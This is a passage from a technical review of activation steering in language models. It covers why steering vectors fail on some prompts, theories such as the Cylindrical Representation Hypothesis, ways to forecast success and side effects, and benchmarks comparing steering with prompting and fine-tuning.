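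Closer agreement between the differences did not produce better vectors either. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five solved examples and a filled-in answer. For each kind, between 29% and 43% of test questions were anti-steerable, and no kind was clearly best. Yet when the prompts included instructions, the differences from individual pairs agreed so well that ten pairs usually gave nearly the same vector as the full set. This is probably because every positive prompt contained the same instruction, so the differences shared its wording as well as the behaviour.

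The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The longer study concludes that the cause is how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts probably can't fix it. However, some of the failures depend on the particular combination of vector and question. In the study's results for individual questions, different vectors often helped different questions, and the effects of the vector built from solved examples were negatively correlated with those of several others.

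The evidence covers one model, one steering method and multiple-choice answers. The measures rank behaviours by how reliably they can be steered, but can't predict whether steering will fail on a particular prompt.

### One push, many gradients

Let S(h) be the score for a behaviour when the hidden state is h. In the experiments above, S is m. The gradient g(h) lists how fast S rises when each coordinate of h increases. For a small push:

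S(h + αv) ≈ S(h) + α g(h) · v

The vector v is the same for every prompt, but g(h) varies because each prompt has its own hidden state h, which the later layers process differently. One vector therefore works on every prompt only if g(h) · v is always positive.

Suppose two prompts have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). The table shows how much two steering vectors of length 1 change the score.

| Steering vector | Prompt 1, gradient (1, 0) | Prompt 2, gradient (−0.5, 1) |
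|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +α | −0.5α |
| (1, 1)/√2 | about +0.71α | about +0.35α |

The vector (1, 0) is the best one for prompt 1, and its average effect is positive, so it would look successful in a study that reported only averages. The vector (1, 1)/√2 has a smaller effect on prompt 1 but works on both prompts. If the gradients were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no vector would work on both, because any vector that helped one prompt would harm the other by the same amount.

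We can describe the answer letters in the same way. Suppose a vector raises m by 1 through the behaviour itself but also pushes towards the letter "B" with a strength of 1.5. Then m rises by 2.5 when "B" is the answer that shows the behaviour and falls by 0.5 when "A" is. With shuffled letters, half the questions would be anti-steerable even though the average change is +1. The effects would also form two clusters, as Tan and colleagues often saw in the datasets that were hard to steer.

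### Why strong pushes are harder to predict

The formula treats S as a straight line, and that becomes less accurate as the push grows. In the mathematical appendix to their benchmark, Cai and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

|error| ≤ ½ M α² ‖v‖²

M is the largest curvature of S near the hidden state, so it limits how quickly the gradient itself can change. The predicted effect grows in proportion to α, while the possible error grows with its square. Take the vector (1, 1)/√2 from the example and an invented curvature of M = 0.2:

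| α | Predicted change, prompt 1 | Predicted change, prompt 2 | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.6 |

At α = 4, the score for prompt 1 must still rise, but the score for prompt 2 could fall. The formula guarantees the right sign only as long as

α < 2 (g · v) / (M ‖v‖²)

which is 7.1 for prompt 1 and 3.5 for prompt 2. The guarantee therefore fails first for the prompts whose gradients agree least with the vector. These are also the prompts that need the largest α for a given effect.

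This is a worst-case result. Cai and colleagues still recommend trying a range of strengths, because nobody knows the local gradients and curvature in practice.

The appendix also shows how much steering can change the behaviour on a given prompt without damaging a quality worth keeping, such as fluency. If θ is the angle between the gradients of the behaviour and the quality, the best push that leaves the quality unchanged to first order achieves |sin θ| of the possible gain, which is 100% at 90 degrees but only 17% at 10 degrees. This angle can differ between hidden states, as the gradients do.

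### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

A model with more independent concepts than dimensions can't give them all perpendicular directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, from May 2026, attributes unstable steering to the resulting overlap rather than to noise that a cleaner vector would remove.

For each prompt, let d be the vector from its current hidden state to one that leads to an answer with the target concept. Under the hypothesis, d is a weighted sum of many concept directions. Each direction has a part along d and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts must cancel in the weighted sum because the sum is d.

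A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely points exactly along any single prompt's d, so it upsets this balance. If the part of the vector perpendicular to d favours the target concept over all the others combined, the concept appears at a low steering strength. Otherwise it appears only at a higher strength or not at all. In the "cylinder" picture, d is the axis, and a plane summarises the most important directions perpendicular to it. Some sectors of this plane help the target concept appear, and others hinder it.

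According to the hypothesis, a researcher can estimate how far a steering vector strays from the axis, but not whether it strays into a helpful sector, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same d. In a plane with concept directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the difference d = (1, 1) could consist of one unit each of the first two concepts, or of 1.41 units of the third alone. The researchers prove that no rule based only on d and v can always tell whether the perpendicular part will help.

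The claim about distance is weaker than it sounds because the proposed measure is the length of the vector's component perpendicular to d, which covers thousands of dimensions, while the effect depends on a two-dimensional plane. A vector can grow longer in perpendicular directions outside that plane without changing its part in the plane.

They tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, using Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Llama-3.3-70B classified each answer as normal, expressing the concept, or corrupted, and its labels matched a human's on 94% of 102 answers. They found d for a test prompt by comparing the model's states with and without an instruction to express the concept.

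One experiment shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector in steps. The smaller this part was, the larger α had to be before the concept appeared and before the text broke down. The hypothesis predicts both trends, but so does a simpler explanation. Shrinking one part of a vector shortens the whole vector, so the same α gives a smaller push.

In another test, they compared pairs of prompts. If d determined the helpful sector, prompts with similar d should respond at similar strengths. For Gemma, the correlation between the similarity of the two d vectors and the gap between the strengths at which the concept first appeared was −0.034, not distinguishable from zero. This is a reason not to judge a new prompt by its resemblance to an old one. It doesn't show that the cylinder is the explanation, because any theory in which responses depend on something other than d predicts the same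 result.

They also mapped single prompts by optimising a series of vectors of different lengths to produce a chosen sentence, using the vectors' main direction as the axis, and trying pushes all around it. In the example they show in detail, pushes to one side made the sentence steadily more likely and pushes to the other side made it less likely, and the two regions stayed in place as the push along the axis grew. This is good evidence that small deviations matter and that their effect depends on the prompt. But the gradient formula alone also predicts a favourable and an unfavourable side, since g(h) · v is positive on one side of the axis and negative on the other.

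Under the hypothesis, gradients might differ between prompts because concepts overlap. No experiment has confirmed this, since nobody knows the true concept directions. The researchers present the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that they cannot verify directly. They did not test long reasoning or agents.

### Predicting success before steering

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looked for a measurement that takes less work than trying every layer. The measurement, A_lin, uses the logit lens, which multiplies an earlier layer's hidden state by the unembedding matrix as though that layer were the last. Among prompts with one-token answers, A_lin is the share for which the correct answer already has the highest score at a given layer.

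If multiplying the steering vector by the unembedding matrix raises the score of the right token, then adding the vector should make that token more likely. A_lin tests whether the model's states at a given layer are arranged this way. It needs no training, and for a model with 32 layers it takes about a thirtieth of the computation of steering at every layer.

Billa built 24 groups of prompts, each with two possible answers and matched wording, and compared the highest A_lin in any layer with the largest rise in the target answer's probability. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91. Questions about continents, for instance, reached an A_lin of about 0.70, and steering on Llama-3.1-8B raised the target's probability by 0.77. The correlation was much lower in some other comparisons:

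| Prompt groups compared | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 matched groups | Five models | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Matched groups with A_lin above 0.1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 to 0.93 |
| Matched groups with A_lin above 0.1 | Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-2-2B | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Groups with different formats and numbers of answers | Not matched | 0.18, not distinguishable from zero |

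Part of the headline correlation comes from groups where A_lin and the steering effect are both near zero. Excluding these groups changes the correlation little on the larger models but removes much of it on the other two. The last row matters most in practice, because the behaviours a user wants to compare rarely have matched wording and the same number of answers.

The measure also helps to choose a layer. On Gemma-2-2B, it picked the best layer or one almost as good in four of five tasks. For geography, it picked layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22, the best layer. In a demonstration on the same model, steering towards "Paris" at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", while the vector had no effect at the middle layer.

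A_lin was also sometimes high when steering had little effect. For questions about gender, it was 0.50, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.012. Billa explains that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase, but it could still have risen by up to 0.6.

These results mostly concern late layers. In four transformer models, A_lin was close to zero for the first 70 to 80% of the network, so the best layer for steering by this measure is usually near the end, where adding a vector has almost the same effect as raising the logit of one word. This suits one-word answers, but it reveals little about tone, reasoning length or other behaviours that researchers steer at middle layers, and Billa's own demonstration with refusals worked at the middle layer. Like the geometric measures, A_lin predicts which concepts and layers will respond to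 steering, but not which prompts will.

### Would better vectors cure the problem?

Better vectors help. The tail-subtracted vectors of Ye and colleagues succeeded far more often than ordinary ones when both were simply added to the hidden state. In principle, a researcher could also look for a vector v that makes g(h) · v positive on every training prompt. Llama-2-7B's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, and Braun and colleagues used 250 questions per vector, so such a vector must exist unless some of the 250 gradients are linear combinations of the others.

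Such a vector might still fail on new questions, whose gradients were not used to choose it. It might also align only weakly with each gradient. It would then need a large α, and the possible error grows with the square of α.

Context-dependent steering addresses the mismatch more directly. Cai and colleagues show that the best small push for a single hidden state follows the gradient at that state, which can be calculated from the model's weights if the behaviour has a differentiable score. The proof behind the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis doesn't rule this out, because it covers only predictions made from d and v alone. Networks that calculate a separate push for each state, such as FLAS, did far better than plain addition, as we would expect from this account.

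But a gradient is useful only if we know which score to raise. That score is the same for every prompt when the goal is lowercase text, but for a logic problem it depends on the right answer, which is the difficulty with K-CAST's vote. Gradients also can't bring out an ability that the model doesn't have. Billa treats this as a separate case, in which even a trained non-linear network can't recover the answer from the hidden states, and expects no steering method to work.

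A written instruction has a further advantage over a push at one token because it also changes the states of earlier tokens, which later layers read through attention. Cai and colleagues prove that, for one context and small changes, the best push does at least as well as any prompt that moves the hidden state by the same distance under the same limits on side effects, but their comparison leaves out this effect on earlier tokens. It also assumes that the push suits that one context, and they establish no limit on the error when the same vector is reused in others.

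Calculating g(h) · v for the questions that moved the wrong way would show how much of the problem context-dependent steering could solve. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun and colleagues did this. A negative value means the vector points the wrong way for that question, so a different direction could help. A positive value means the push was too strong for the straight-line formula to hold, and a smaller α might be enough.

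## What else changes when a model is steered?

A vector can have the intended effect on every prompt and still change things the researcher wanted to keep. Such side effects can arise in at least three ways. Adding the vector may move the hidden state outside its normal range. The contrastive pairs may also have differed in a second property, which the vector then includes. Or two behaviours may share a direction inside the model, so that no choice of pairs could separate them.

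| Cause | Expected pattern | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The state leaves its normal range | Many abilities get worse, whichever way the researcher pushes | A weaker push |
| The pairs contain a second property | That property changes too, and reverses when the push reverses | Better pairs |
| Two behaviours share a direction | Steering either one changes the other, whatever the pairs | Removing the overlap, at some cost to the target |

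Several causes can act at once, and few experiments try to separate them.

### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered state has zero probability of matching any state that a real prompt can produce. Prompts can be listed one by one, so their states take up zero volume in the continuous space of possible states. The theorem also covers tiny pushes, which do no noticeable harm, so it can't explain why strong pushes ruin the text. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a state becomes less usable the further it moves from the region of normal states.

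*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to move steered states back towards ordinary ones. In the base version of Llama 8B, this gave a better trade-off between fluency and the strength of the target concept, so steering probably does part of its damage by pushing states out of their normal range.

Distance can't be the only factor, though. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured perplexity on Wikipedia text while steering against fabrication. As the steering strength increased from 0.5 to 1.5, perplexity rose from 8 to 276 with a vector taken from the tokens of answers, but only from 5 to 14 with one taken from the last token of the prompt. Random vectors left perplexity near its normal level, although they too produce states that no prompt would. Steering probably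 does the most harm along the few dozen directions that, according to Shafran and Geva, the later layers respond to strongly.

### A second property in the examples

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with up to 70 billion parameters, as the models wrote summaries. On Qwen 3 32B, the vector for toxic language also made the summaries more negative, but the vector for negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. The training pairs probably explain this. The toxic texts were hostile in tone, which made them more negative than the neutral texts they were paired with, but a negative sentence about food need not be toxic.

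*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 control methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. This could happen if the vector also carried a second property, or if the target and the improved score depended on the same direction, but general damage to the model wouldn't produce this pattern.

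### Can side effects be forecast?

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tracked 67 behaviours, such as initiative, thoroughness, using analogies and admitting uncertainty. The behaviours came from general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. Difference-in-means vectors reliably steered 52 of them on Gemma-3-4B, 52 on Gemma-3-12B and 47 on Qwen2.5-7B. Ong and colleagues applied each of these vectors to 96 prompts at five strengths, and a judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They used only strengths that raised perplexity by at most 20%, so incoherent text can't explain most of their findings.

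Steering one behaviour reliably changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policy raised its initiative by 1.09 points. About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse overall. The main pattern in unsteered answers accounted for only about 10% of the variation, so overlapping definitions don't explain the result.

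Steering towards one behaviour can increase another, even when steering towards the second reduces the first. This happened in 18 to 26% of pairs with reliable effects both ways. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A shared direction alone can't explain such pairs, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. The cosine explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

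The forecasting method therefore represents the steered behaviour by its vector v and the measured behaviour by a linear probe r:

forecast = (W v) · r

W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear four or five layers later. Ong and colleagues fitted W and the probes to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, behaviour A has the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and behaviour B has (0.5, 1) as both its vector and its probe. Steering towards A then raises B by 0.5, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.45, which would suggest an increase in both cases.

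The table shows how well the forecasts predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. It covers the tenth of forecasts with the largest predicted effects.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, Ong and colleagues' method | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Correct, cosine between vectors | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Correct where the real effect was also large | 90% | 97% | 91% |
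| Share of all large effects among these forecasts | 19% | 23% | 18% |

Always guessing the more common direction was right 50 to 58% of the time. The method clearly beats that, but its lead over the cosine is too small to distinguish from chance. Its advantage over the cosine is clearer in ranking the side effects of a new vector. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured one, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. These correlations cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise well. The method also works for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

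The forecasts are worse at finding the largest side effects. A simple average of how much each behaviour had changed under other vectors did better, but it requires many steering experiments. The forecasts are therefore most useful for deciding what to test first. The underlying scores also need more checking against human ratings, because one researcher's blind ratings agreed well enough with the judge on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

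### How writing gets worse with strength

In the summarisation study, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. The vector controls readability, and positive strengths push towards simpler language.

| Strength | Faithful to the source | Fluent | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
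| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Quality falls in both steering directions, which is expected if the state is leaving its normal range. Most of the damage occurs once stronger steering has little further effect on the target. At a strength of −1, the simplicity score had already fallen from 0.80 to 0.17. Doubling the strength lowered it by only another 0.11 but cut the fluency score by more than half.

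Braun and colleagues describe a model that first invents facts to suit the steering, then at higher strengths repeats words associated with the vector. One article reported criticism of the airline Finnair for flying through Ukrainian airspace. Steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The table doesn't show invention coming before repetition, since fluency falls faster than faithfulness. Readability vectors led to fewer inventions than sentiment vectors did.

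Models are harder to steer towards behaviours that their safety training suppresses. Llama 8B produced no toxic summaries below a strength of about 2, and at that strength its text had already badly deteriorated. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly degraded the output of smaller ones. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), which includes human ratings, the quality of text steered towards disgust, fear, anger or surprise stayed stable up to a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2 on that study's scale and then declined.

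### Effects on safety and social behaviour

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The targets were refusal, hallucination and social bias. With 18 datasets, they also measured flattery, favouritism towards brands, honesty, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. They summarise the side effects in one number:

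entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Changes of +0.02, −0.02 and −0.20 on three other tests give an entanglement of 0.12, which is the root mean square of the changes. Squaring gives large changes more weight and makes improvements count as much as losses.

Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviours such as flattery worsened most, by up to 76%, and commonsense morality fell by up to 26% when refusal was the steering target. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model.

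The side effects depended on how the steering vector was computed as well as on its target. Two vectors were meant to reduce unsupported claims in Llama-3.1-8B. The one from principal component analysis reduced contradictions of the source text, a related fault, while the one from a difference in means increased them. A direction shared by the two faults would have moved both the same way, so at least one vector must have contained something else. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause but did not test this.

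Siu and colleagues, and Goyal and Daumé (2026) in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that steering for a harmless goal can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Choosing a vector far from the refusal direction does not guarantee that refusal is preserved. On Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.24 between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal.

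### How to measure side effects

Researchers can use ordinary tasks to check whether a steered model keeps its general ability, provided they test the chosen setting on new questions. *How Far Can You Steer?* steered seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and allowed a loss of at most 1, 3 or 5 points on three multiple-choice tests. On new data, 9 of 24 settings still had the intended effect and met the 1-point limit, compared with 40 of 55 for the 3-point limit and 43 of 56 for the 5-point limit. Some failures at the 1-point limit may be noise, since a loss that small is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions.

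The tests should also include written answers. Steering with the settings chosen under the 3-point limit lowered scores by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not used to choose them. The evidence is mixed, because the test used only 64 problems, the loss was clear in just 14 of 56 cases, and Goyal and Daumé saw little loss on GSM8K with most methods. But Siu and colleagues' reassuring result for reasoning comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, where a model can choose the right letter even if its written reasoning has become much worse.

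Perplexity is quick to measure, but the result depends on the text. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that steering every layer of Gemma-2-2B raised perplexity by 24 to 26% on human-written comments, compared with the 1.5 to 7.2% reported earlier on Wikipedia text. Researchers should therefore measure it on text similar to what the model will process in practice.

Side effects are most likely to show up on tasks close to the target. Yuan and Vlachos's vector, for example, ruined answers on rules the model had mastered. Goyal and Daumé tested at three levels: general ability, a closely related behaviour that should stay the same, and that same behaviour under unfamiliar prompts. Most methods passed the first two and failed the third. Yang and colleagues also found side effects on unfamiliar prompts. When they moved from English to four other languages on Gemma 2 2B, steering with a difference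 in means expressed the concept as strongly as before, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 on a scale of 0 to 2.

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of equal size is a weak test of whether a side effect is specific to the learned direction or would follow from any disturbance, because most random directions barely affect the later layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* also scaled random vectors until they disturbed next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did, and they still produced almost none of the target behaviour. The same comparison would be a good test for side effects. Ong and colleagues' random directions changed the judge's scores by only 0.007 points, but that control covered six combinations with one sample each.

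### Which remedies work?

The best-supported remedy is a smaller intervention. Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-word probabilities on harmless requests by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering had a larger effect on its targets, refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Changing fewer tokens can also help. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, adding a compassion vector to every token at strengths of 4 or more lengthened answers from about 360 to 1,000 tokens. Two variants that changed only the tokens on the wrong side of a probe's boundary kept answers at or below normal length.

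*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers only some tokens, restores the original length of each steered state and limits its projection on the steering vector. These safeguards improved the text without weakening the steering. The method also penalises repeated words, so part of the improvement may come from that penalty. Interventions on heads or single coordinates also limit how much of the model's hidden state is changed.

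Conditional steering works when the condition is easy to recognise. For refusal, a CAST-style test kept the full target effect, with entanglement close to that of the filtered version. It did worse for bias, because the test prompts resembled ordinary requests and steering switched on too often. Braun and colleagues applied a condition to each token, skipping tokens already further along the vector than the average positive example. On Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the loss of quality by 0.05 to 0.1 for sentiment and readability, but weakened the readability effect by 0.18 to 0.41 on its own scale.

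Removing unwanted components has the weakest support. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) corrects several vectors for their overlap, and the more they overlap, the stronger the pushes must be. Average perplexity was 2.27 without steering, 2.48 with plain steering and 2.60 with the correction, so the loss of fluency is small. But Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which behaviours still interfered with each other after researchers had made their vectors perpendicular. Their own finding that the cosine explains so little of the variation also suggests that removing overlap is not enough to prevent interference.

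Goyal and Daumé tested a method that removes a steering vector's overlap with the direction for a related behaviour. On familiar prompts, steering with the resulting vector lowered the related behaviour's score by at most 3 points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On unfamiliar prompts, the score fell by 9 to 25 points, compared with 15 to 28 for a difference-in-means vector. The method can remove only the overlap found in the example prompts, which may be why it protected the related behaviour less on unfamiliar ones.

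## Does steering beat asking the model or training it?

Prompting and fine-tuning have side effects too, so a fair comparison has to test them and steering on the same tasks and measure side effects as well as the intended effect.

### AxBench

The standard comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), which compares ways to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. The 500 concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contained the concept, and the unsteered model supplied 72 ordinary answers. The steering methods built their vectors from both sets, and the fine-tuning methods trained on the answers that contained the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which the researchers put before the request.

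A judge model rated each answer for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, on the 0-to-2 scale that Jin and colleagues later used for FLAS. The overall score is again the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

One model steered towards alcohol gave the correct French for "good evening" and then told the user to drink responsibly. It got 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. Another model, steered towards China, described Beijing when the user asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It got 0 for relevance, which made its overall score 0.

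For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five requests, and tested it on five others. The table gives the average scores for steering at layer 20.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trains a small change to hidden states) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
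| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Probe weights | 0.091 | 0.108 |

Prompting performed best on both models, and its lead was much larger on the bigger one. The simple vectors were far better at detecting concepts in text than at steering the model's output. In detection, the difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.942 and the probe weights 0.940.

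Software wrote the SAE feature descriptions used in the test, and it tended to describe single words and miss broader ideas. This put SAEs at a disadvantage that has little to do with steering, and Wu and colleagues say it partly explains their poor scores.

### The SAE replies

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) kept the AxBench concepts but chose features by their effect on the model's output, which nearly tripled the SAE scores on Gemma 2 9B. Even tripling the original score of 0.191 would give 0.57, about half of what prompting scored.

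In their May 2026 reply, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with Stack Exchange tags. They dropped features with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, trying 20 values on 20 requests. They present this as a second change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report tuning the strength for each concept too, so the labels are the main difference.

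With the new labels, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B about matched the LoRA scores from AxBench on several of the 11 Stack Exchange forums. The comparison is loose because the LoRA scores are for different concepts and layers. The claim in the paper's title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is true of the difference in means but not of prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" makes a clearer prompt than an automatic feature description.

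The ratings for the concept alone were nearly equal, so most of the remaining gap must come from relevance and fluency. Some of it may also come from the judge, which gave one answer steered towards "cavalry" a 0 for the concept even though the answer turned a chicken into a horse. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with SAEs, and they describe feature steering as a form of "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

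### Trained interventions that score higher than prompting

Some trained methods beat prompting on the AxBench score. For concepts from its training set, FLAS scored 1.025 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.185 on the 9B model. A-PSR, the strongest version of the method in *Steer Like the LLM*, adjusts how strongly it steers each token at every layer. It scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B. At the same level of coherence, A-PSR also brought out character traits slightly more strongly than a written prompt on two Llama models (92.5 against 91.5 out of 100, and 96.4 against 95.7) and much more strongly on Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 against 71.6).

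A method that imitates prompting can outperform it because of how the method is trained. For the traits, the researchers had the model answer under a written instruction, discarded the answers in which the instruction had failed or the text was incoherent, and trained on the rest. On AxBench, A-PSR led because it expressed the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model its answers became noticeably less relevant to the request.

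Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off more broadly, comparing steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the two Gemma 2 models. They averaged the losses in eleven areas, including mathematics, general knowledge, fluency, social bias and resistance to attempts to get past safety training. On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the written prompt without a larger average loss. The table shows part of the result for the 2B model. The changes are on the judge's scale of 0 to 2, and the last column is the share of the improvement in the overall score that remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

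| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

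Fine-tuning's extra effect comes with the same kind of drawbacks as trained steering's. The distinction between the two is also unclear, since AxBench counts LoReFT as fine-tuning and Yang and colleagues count it as steering. The conclusion in favor of prompting depends on giving all eleven losses equal weight. A user who cares mainly about the concept might accept A-PSR's losses, but the plain difference in means is worse than the prompt in every column.

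### Instructions in RealControlBench

The concepts in AxBench are topics for a model to mention, but people want to control other behavior too. RealControlBench, from October 2026, covers five domains: following instructions, deciding when to use a tool, solving mathematics problems, reasoning more briefly, and judging whether an action is safe. Cai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. They compared the unsteered model, a written instruction and six internal methods: difference in means, PCA of the hidden states, PCA of the paired differences, probe weights, ITI and, on Gemma only, a single SAE feature.

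For instructions, they built the vectors from 100 questions with and without the rule and tested them on 200 others, a sample from the benchmark's larger pools. An answer succeeded if a program confirmed that it followed the rule and a judge model rated it coherent and adequate. The table shows the best internal method for each rule, then the written instruction.

| Rule | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
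|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 89.5% / 97.5% | 82.5% / 90.0% | 89.0% / 88.5% |
| Exactly one sentence | 71.0% / 94.0% | 29.0% / 93.0% | 13.0% / 86.0% |
| No commas | 31.0% / 95.0% | 33.0% / 91.0% | 63.5% / 92.5% |
| End with a question | 15.5% / 94.0% | 3.5% / 89.0% | 6.0% / 89.0% |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 91.5% | 0% / 93.5% |

Averaged over the five rules, the written instruction succeeded in 89.9 to 95.6% of cases, while the best single internal method for each model succeeded in 28.0 to 39.3%. Steering came close to the written instruction only on the lowercase rule. On Qwen, 16% of the unsteered answers already ended with a question, so every internal method slightly lowered the success rate on that rule.

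The failure on the closing sentence is the most informative. Averaging may have erased that sentence from the vectors of Stolfo and colleagues, but it can't explain the failure here, because the sentence was the same in every prompt. Timing is the likelier cause.

ITI did worst, averaging 0.5 to 3.2%, partly because of how it chooses attention heads. On Qwen, between 643 and 745 of the 1,152 heads, depending on the rule, perfectly separated prompts with the rule from prompts without it on 40 validation examples. ITI steers only 48 heads, so an arbitrary tie-break decided which ones.

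### Tool use

In the tool tests, the model has to call a tool, ask the user for a missing detail, or say that no available tool can do the job. When a user says "Adjust the sound level", for instance, the model should ask for the volume before calling anything. On Qwen, PCA made the right decision slightly more often than the written instruction did. On the other two models the instruction was far ahead:

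| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision, unsteered | 25.7% | 38.7% |
| Right decision, best internal method | 29.2% | 46.3% |
| Right decision, written instruction | 41.0% | 65.7% |
| Right decision and successful follow-up, best internal method | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| Right decision and successful follow-up, written instruction | 20.8% | 45.3% |

Once the user's follow-up supplies the missing information, the model should call the tool. But Cai and colleagues kept the same vector on, so a vector that makes the model ask questions kept pushing it to ask, which probably prevented some successes. Each example also seems to have received the vector for its own correct action. A user who doesn't know in advance whether the model should call the tool, ask or decline couldn't choose the vector that way.

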